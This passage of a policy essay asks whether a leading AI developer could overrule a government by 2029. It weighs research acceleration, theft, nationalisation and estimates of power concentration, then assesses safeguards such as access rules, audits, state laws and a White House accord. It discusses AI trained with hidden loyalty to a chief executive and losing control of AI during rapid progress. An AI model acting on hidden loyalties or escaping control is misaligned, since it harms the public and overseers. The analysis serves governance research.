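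Another reason to expect faster progress is technical. In Forethought's newsletter, James Tillman writes that early reasoning models improved with more computing power only up to roughly the largest amount they had used on a single task in training, while some recent models keep improving far beyond it. A developer might therefore find it worthwhile to use a hundred or ten thousand times as much on one important problem, such as finding a more efficient way to train models. Tillman thinks this probably brings the most impressive capabilities sooner and changes the race between developers. It should also favour companies with a lot of spare computing power.

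The acceleration could still be weak. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that runaway feedback between better AI and faster research may never start, or may end quickly and let slower developers catch up. Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas, so a limited supply of chips could hold back research however fast they think.

**A short lead becomes a large gap.** This premise follows mostly from arithmetic. Suppose two companies progress at the same speed, with the leader three months ahead. Each company's progress becomes ten times as fast when it reaches what Cotra calls AI research parity, roughly the point at which AI is as good at AI research as people are. The leader has three months at the higher speed before its rival reaches parity. By then it is ahead by thirty months of progress at the old speed.

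The size of the gap depends on how much progress accelerates and how long the leader is alone. The table shows the gap, in months of progress at the old speed, for a follower that reaches parity after three months by its own efforts or after one month by copying the leader's system.

| Speed of research after parity | Follower arrives after three months | Follower copies the system after one month |
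|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 6 | 2 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 10 |

Even in the bottom row, the follower that arrives unaided is only three months behind in calendar time. If it goes through the same acceleration, it will reach the leader's current level in three months, and if progress reaches a limit, it will catch up completely. The leader's advantage is very large but brief, unless the company uses the time to make it last. It might buy up the chips its rivals need, which is the outcome Altman reportedly warned staff about.

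A follower could also catch up by theft. According to thezvi, Christiano thinks that if a developer built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance it would leak or somebody would steal it. He rightly regards this as a danger, but it would also make a monopoly harder to keep.

Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that competition between several companies with closed models already makes monopoly less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the likelihood further. This describes the present market well but only partly answers Cotra, who starts from close competition and argues that it could end. To rebut Cotra, Naam would need to show that competitors will stay close to the leader after AI takes over the research. They might do so by copying the leader's methods or, if the leader sells its models, by using them in their own research.

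**Nobody else can defend against the leader.** The best evidence for this premise comes from cybersecurity. Cotra points out that AI can now find so many flaws in important software that its developers have to rely on AI to find and fix them in time. Cotra writes that we might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". If only one company had AI good enough to find the worst flaws, everyone would need that company's help to defend against its own product.

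Cotra's other examples are hypothetical: fraud too fast for human auditors, propaganda that could persuade us of almost anything, and drones that could hunt down anyone. The LessWrong post mentions some evidence about persuasion from a UK government study, in which AI models were more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. But the people in those chats had little to lose by changing their minds, unlike a minister whom a company asks to give up power.

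A government also doesn't have to match the company's AI in every field. It can disconnect a network or send police to a data centre, and a company that is very good at hacking may still be unable to keep the police out. The premise holds against a state only if the leader's AI can stop people from doing simple physical things like these.

**The leading company can turn its position into power.** Cotra describes two ways. First, the police and armed forces might come to depend completely on the company's AI. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government. Second, the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

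A company that wants the state to depend on its AI has to sell the AI and wait for ministries and armies to install it, which may take longer than the company's lead lasts. Meanwhile, the government can buy from other suppliers. A company that keeps its AI to itself avoids this delay, but it has to build things. Even a perfect weapon design needs materials, factories and test sites, which would be hard to hide from the host country's government.

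Physical bottlenecks also limit the AI. The LessWrong post notes that even open-weight models run on hardware from a few suppliers. A developer that no longer needs engineers still needs chips, and Stead and Hobbs report that most of these come from Nvidia and TSMC. Robots might eventually build chip factories without human help, but better software alone would not free a developer from this dependence. Some developers have more physical assets than others. According to a Forethought podcast, SpaceX, which owns xAI, could give the United States about 99% of the world's space launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. However, launch sites are easy to find, and troops can occupy them.

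The premise that the leading developers are close to one another has the best support of the five, and the arithmetic is sound if the acceleration happens. The argument is weakest where it infers power over a state from a gap in capability. Cotra describes what the company could do with its AI but says little about what the government would do meanwhile.

### Why governments are the main obstacle

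A reader called Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely. The president's administration would then have a great deal of control over what frontier AI is trained to value and when companies release it, which Linch did not find reassuring. If the state takes over the leading company, the test claim becomes false, because the company can no longer overrule anyone. But power may be more concentrated than before, since the same people control the AI, the police and the army.

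In the Anthropic dispute, several agencies blocked Claude within hours of the President's order, which shows how quickly a government can act against a developer it distrusts. But the Pentagon had other vendors, whereas in Cotra's scenario no other vendor's AI would be good enough. The government might then hesitate to cut the company off, which would give it more reason to seize the company and its models.

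nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts numbers on these possibilities. The post first appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, on the assumption that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Heads of government are involved in most of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to about 8%.

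nonplus gives one main reason for the lower figure: a company's own government stands in its way, because officials can notice its growing power and are able to intervene. A president who wants to seize power has no such authority above them. They still face courts, a legislature and an army that may refuse, but these are the checks that loyal AI would weaken.

The figures mix gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a route into steps helps people notice inconsistencies in their opinions, but it adds no new evidence. The results can also be very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If a route has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. Raising each step to 60%, which few people could confidently tell apart from 50%, doubles the total to 13%. The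 ranges are wide, as nonplus acknowledges. The ordering of the routes is more useful than the numbers, because it rests on a reason that we can examine.

That reason holds only if the government notices in time. Companies can hide what their internal models can do, and 80,000 Hours worries that progress could be too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. The government, the company's main obstacle, must also want to stop it. A head of government who expects to share the company's power may protect it instead, as in nonplus's joint route.

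We can't read the 8% as the probability of the test claim, because it depends on two assumptions that may be false. If someone thinks there is an even chance that both hold, the routes led by companies add only about four percentage points to their overall estimate. The outcome in the test claim is also easier to reach, because a company could overrule one government on one law without its chief executive controlling the future. But the test claim has a deadline of 2029, whereas nonplus allows for superintelligence at any time this century.

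### Having the capacity and using it

The estimates also combine two questions that the test claim separates: whether a few people could take control of the future, and whether they would actually take and keep it. The test claim is true once the company could win, even if it never tries.

80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with an invented company, Apex AI, whose AI learns in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Afraid of China, the US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives are strong enough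 to seize control of the council openly, but they don't need to, because their AI drafts most of the proposals and evaluates the options.

In this story, the state takes charge of AI development and the company becomes more powerful as a result. Nationalisation therefore doesn't settle who has power, and an assessor also has to ask whose advice the officials in charge rely on. The story contains no coup either, so someone looking only for a coup would miss the company's gain in power.

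Hadshar described a quieter version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. People happily go along with this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else believes.

There are also reasons to expect restraint. In Forethought's podcast on space, Avi Parrack considers whether American dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, and expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A company might show the same restraint, because its executives would risk prison if an attempt to defy a government failed, and because, as Bales argues about AI systems, trade is often more beneficial than force. These reasons make defiance less likely, but they don't show that the company lacks the power to do it.

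### The test claim under these forecasts

A company's chance of keeping an unlicensed model on sale for a year by the end of 2029 depends heavily on the country. If the country is small and the data centres are abroad, the company may manage it without any of the developments in this section. It mainly needs residents who want the model, a way to collect payment, and a home government that leaves it alone. Advanced AI would help by making the model more attractive and a ban more harmful to the country.

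If the country is the United States and the company's staff and computers are there, the claim is false today. It would become true if all of the following happened:

- AI research accelerated so much that neither rivals nor the state could match the leader.
- The gap lasted long enough for the company to secure something durable, such as control of the AI that the police and army depend on.
- The company's AI reliably obeyed the company.
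- The government failed to intervene while it still could.

Faster progress makes some of these conditions more likely and others less likely. It widens the gap and gives the government less time to react, but it also gives the company less time to build factories, sell its AI to the army, or ensure its AI is under control. According to thezvi, Christiano thinks that in a rapid acceleration we would quite likely lose control of the AI at some point. If that happened, the AI might overrule the government, but the company would not have done so.

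If all four conditions hold, a leading developer could probably defy even the United States. They are unlikely to all hold by the end of 2029, mainly because a government that sees the danger can seize a company's buildings long before the company can defend them. This judgement would change if the developer's internal models pulled far ahead of anything it sold and the armed forces came to rely on that company's AI with no working substitute.

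People who overestimate a developer's future power often assume that needing less help means being able to overcome resistance. They can explain why the company will no longer need its engineers, but not what it will do if the police arrive at the data centre. Others assume that a government that can punish a developer today will always be able to, but that ability may depend on having other suppliers. The Pentagon might have treated Anthropic differently if no other company had made a good enough model.

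## Choosing safeguards: what each account of power recommends

The Pentagon's other vendors protected it against Anthropic, although nobody had hired them for that purpose. Anyone who wants to limit a developer's power deliberately has to choose a kind of protection, and the choice depends on what they think power is. Consider again the pensions ministry whose payments run on a model that the developer can switch off. It might try any of four remedies:

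1. The ministry keeps a working copy of the model that the developer cannot reach.
2. The developer cannot switch the model off unless a judge enters a second key.
3. The ministry trains its own staff and stores its records so that any supplier could take over within a week.
4. The developer publishes its policy on switching models off.

On the agential account, a safeguard works if it removes a capacity or lets someone else block its use. The working copy removes the developer's capacity to stop payments, and the second key lets a judge block the shutdown. A law that only punished the developer afterwards would be weaker, because the pensioners would already have missed their rent.

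On the relational account, a safeguard has to make power over people accountable or legitimate, so the judge's key may be enough even though the switch still exists. A structural theorist would choose the trained staff and portable records, because limiting one developer changes little if the ministry will depend on the next one in the same way. Publishing the policy only informs the public, which helps if readers can act on what they learn.

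### Lazar on legitimate power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar sets out what would make power over people legitimate. We should ask three questions about it:

- **What do people use the power for?** The ends have to be justified, for example because they are fair or make people's lives better.
- **How do they use it?** Lazar borrows standards from the rule of law. Decision-makers should treat like cases alike, and the people affected should be able to understand a decision and contest it. Someone should also be able to review the decision-makers' conduct and dismiss them for persistent misconduct.
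- **Who uses it?** They need proper authority within the institution. The more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that this authority comes from those people.

Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse to write political advertisements in the month before an election. The purpose may be good, but the company would still fail on the "how" question if the model refused one party more often than another, or if a candidate had no way to appeal. Even if the company fixed both problems, it would still be setting rules for an election without authority from the voters.

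A developer's good record therefore answers only the first question, and that answer may not hold for long. Lazar points out that Twitter's 2022 change of leadership showed how easily intentions can change with a new owner.

Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that we should not simply eliminate this kind of governing power, because people can exercise it properly. The relational and agential remedies differ here. Most people want somebody to be able to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon, and removing that capacity would make them less safe. They can reasonably want rules for how it is used instead. But rules restrain a developer only if someone can enforce them after the developer stops cooperating, and the agential account makes that problem easier to see than the relational account does.

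### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra would require AI companies to offer anyone paid access to every model they use internally. The leading company would keep its model but lose its exclusive access. Governments could use the model to find flaws in their own software, and rivals could use it for research. In the earlier example, a follower that copied the leader's system after one month was ten months of progress behind, instead of thirty. A follower that could buy equally good access on the first day might hardly fall behind.

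Without the word "equally", a company could comply by charging a prohibitive price, or by selling a little access while running a million copies itself. The company with the most chips could also get better answers from the same model by using more computing power for each task. The rule would therefore have to cover price and computing capacity as well as the model.

A strict version of Cotra's rule would also help attackers. Anthropic first offered Mythos only for defensive cybersecurity work. Under the rule, it could not have kept using the model internally without also selling it to people who wanted to hack hospitals. Requiring sales to several vetted buyers, including rivals and more than one branch of government, would avoid much of this danger, but someone would have to vet the buyers.

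A relational theorist would welcome the fact that the developer can no longer choose who may buy. A structural theorist might worry that if everyone can buy the best model, competitors will stop making their own, and the whole economy will depend on one company's product.

Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them to do otherwise. If this worked, it would remove the capacity that matters most for the test claim, because even a chief executive who owned all the AI in the country's ministries would be unable to use it against them.

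Having a model follow only the law would also change the balance in a dispute like Anthropic's with the Department of War. Such a model would have sided with the Department on anything the law didn't address, which Anthropic thought included some kinds of AI surveillance. It would also have refused an unlawful order from the President, so obeying the law is different from obeying the government. But much would depend on who interprets unclear laws for the model.

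As Cotra says, both proposals need a third party to verify compliance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has an incentive not to upset that client, even if its staff are honest. A public fund that collected fees from all developers and assigned the evaluators would remove much of that incentive.

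### Davidson and colleagues' mitigations

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, have independent groups audit it for hidden loyalties, secure it against tampering by their own senior executives, and share its capabilities with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to seize power.

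That last limit removes a capacity, whereas buying from several suppliers adds a check. If one of three suppliers has built in a hidden loyalty, the other two suppliers' systems can resist. But the check is only as good as the suppliers' independence. Cotra expects different countries' military AI systems to go through broadly similar training, and the same could be true of suppliers within one country. If all three started from the same compromised model, buying from three suppliers would protect the army no better than buying from one.

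Securing a model against executives removes a narrower capacity. At SpaceX, Musk could still openly order a change to Grok, but he could not make one secretly. A relational theorist would count that as progress, because people can contest a decision only if they know about it. An audit informs people, but it adds a check only if a bad result stops the army from using the model.

None of these measures would restore the bargaining power that soldiers and civil servants lose when machines do their work. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders replaces part of what their refusals used to achieve, but whether the AI refuses then depends on whoever trains it.

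### Keeping several developers level

Competition between developers is one of the better safeguards on the agential account. If several developers always had equally good models, customers could leave any one of them, and a government could cut one off without losing the technology. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI considers competition a way to prevent power from gathering in a single organisation.

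On the relational account, a close tie between developers lets people switch from one to another but gives them no vote. If every developer refuses the same requests, a user who disagrees has no alternative. On the structural account, a tie may do harm, because close competition pushes companies to automate before they are ready. Cotra raises the similar problem that a tighter race leaves less slack for keeping AI under control. She also thinks such a tie would be hard to engineer precisely.

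According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei has proposed a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait might achieve his stated aim of keeping humans involved in AI development, but it would not close the gap between companies. Suppose the leader reaches AI research parity on 1 January and the follower on 1 April. With a 90-day wait, they start using their models for research on 1 April and 30 June, so the leader is still three months ahead when progress speeds up.

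The result changes if we combine the wait with Cotra's sale rule and count the 90 days from when the leader finishes the model. The follower can then buy the leader's model in January, and both can start using it for research on 1 April.

### Public ownership

On the agential account, public ownership removes the danger in the test claim only by moving the leading developer's capacity to the state. A relational theorist would ask whether a legislature or one person controls the state's AI. A structural theorist might welcome the end of the profit motive, but would add that a state competing with other states has its own reasons to replace people with machines.

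Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. If the US government bought every SpaceX share that Musk doesn't hold, it would have less than 18% of the votes and could not outvote him on any matter that needs only a simple majority. Officials who formally run a developer may still depend on its staff and models for advice, as the story of Apex AI illustrates.

### Measures in force or announced

American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and those developers have made voluntary commitments. So far, these measures mostly inform people or add weak checks.

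| Measure | Takes away a capacity | Adds a check | Informs the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | A small one, by protecting whistleblowers | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | A small one, through fines | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | Yes, through independent audits from 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | No | Only while companies choose to comply | Very little |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes, if they became binding | Yes, if somebody verified the safeguards | Yes, through OpenAI's own figures |

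Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, calls them transparency legislation. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is about what Anthropic pays SpaceX every 35 minutes under their contract.

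The Illinois law goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can discover violations of a company's own safety rules that the company might never have admitted. Whether that restrains the company depends on what regulators, customers or courts do with the report.

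SB 53's whistleblower protection is a different kind of check because it makes it safer for employees to speak up. But it works only while some employees know what the developer is doing. A developer that handed its research over to loyal AI would still comply with the rule, but the rule would no longer check its power.

Critics disagree about whether such laws are too weak or too strong. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warns that a federal law limited to disclosure could legitimise the industry's conduct while blocking stricter state laws. It cites a facial recognition law in Washington state, passed with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. The American Conservative argues that heavier regulation would crush new companies and create a cartel of established ones. Both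 objections are structural, since they concern the market and the political system rather than any one company's conduct. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses the concern about new companies. The concern about weak laws is harder to address, though Amodei argues that evidence from disclosure can help legislators write better-targeted laws later.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of safeguards the accord says companies should have: internal controls on their models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

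The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise, and said he would name an overseer after consulting the industry.

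The board committee could be a real check on a chief executive whom the directors can dismiss, but SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss theirs. The controls also concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems. A company could meet all of these requirements with a model secretly loyal to its chief executive, as long as the auditors did not look for such loyalty.

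NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Passing each threshold would require adequate safeguards. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it became too intelligent.

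A binding limit would take a capacity away from every developer, including the leader. Unlike a waiting period, it could also keep developers at a similar level. The leader would have to stop at the threshold while the others caught up, unless it demonstrated its safeguards before they reached it. That would ease the conflict Cotra describes between close competition and safety, because no developer could gain by skipping the safety work.

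But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who suggested such limits a week earlier, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

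OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which shows that a developer can stop when it wants to, but not that anyone else could make it stop. The proposal also does poorly on Lazar's "who" question. It relies on agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role, even though Altman says that society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

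### A safeguard that strengthens a president

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties, after which the government could block the release of a dangerous model. On the agential account, this is the strongest of the measures for a national government, because it gives the state the capacity to block a model before it causes harm.

Suppose Congress passes such a law and lets the president dismiss the head of the new agency. In its first year, the agency blocks a model that could help amateurs make a dangerous virus. In its second year, a developer refuses to let the government use its model to surveil Americans. The agency finds the developer's next model unsafe and keeps its reasons secret on security grounds. A rival that accepted the president's terms gets approval within a week. After that, the president may not need to ask for anything,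 because the other developers will guess what he wants. The president would then have what Abizadeh calls elicitory power over them.

Some evidence suggests that a government might behave like this. Judge Lin found that the Trump administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Brennan and colleagues report that the administration had also dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy of the federal rules. One reader of a LessWrong post about Davidson and colleagues' work imagined, without endorsing the idea, a cynical world in which leaders respond to the risk of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories.

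The agency has succeeded by the test claim's standard, since the company is less able to overrule the government. But power may be more concentrated than before. The law improves the answer to Lazar's "who" question, because an elected president has a better claim than a chief executive to make such decisions. Decisions made for secret reasons and with favouritism still fail the "how" question.

A better law would separate the people who assess a model from those who can block it, and let someone else overrule both. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. He also wants protections against political favouritism. One possible protection is to let the agency block a model at once, but make the block lapse after 60 days unless a court confirms it on published grounds. Sixty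 days is about two thirds of a three-month lead, so a president could still badly hurt a leading developer with a block that no court would uphold. The law should therefore forbid a second block on the same evidence and make the government pay for an unlawful one.

Other safeguards would limit what a president can do with AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends more oversight between branches of government and more use of AI by legislatures and courts, so they can keep up with an automated executive branch. Amodei suggests letting judges or a legal review panel switch off autonomous weapons, and banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He would also give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. These measures give blocking capacities to people who work for neither the company nor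 the president. Legislators would be wise to put them in the same law as the power to block models, because a president who already had that power would have little reason to sign a later law restricting it.

A ban would avoid the transfer of power if it also bound the government. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Under such a ban, neither a company nor a president could use this kind of AI to get around other people's refusals. But someone would need the power to inspect data centres to enforce the ban, and other countries might keep developing the AI. Amodei opposes a ban partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

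Supporters of a safeguard can easily overlook a transfer of power because they are thinking about the company the safeguard restrains. They can usually say what the company will no longer be able to do, but not who could dismiss the enforcer. Anyone who recommends a safeguard should know who could do so before the law passes.

A small country that bans a model may need a foreign government to keep the model off residents' phones. If the developer and its data centres are in the United States, an American agency could stop the model in a day, while the country's own regulator could not. Relying on that agency would make the country safer from the company but dependent on the American president's goodwill. The country could reduce that dependence by joining with other countries to block payments to the developer, or by making sure its ministries could work without the model.
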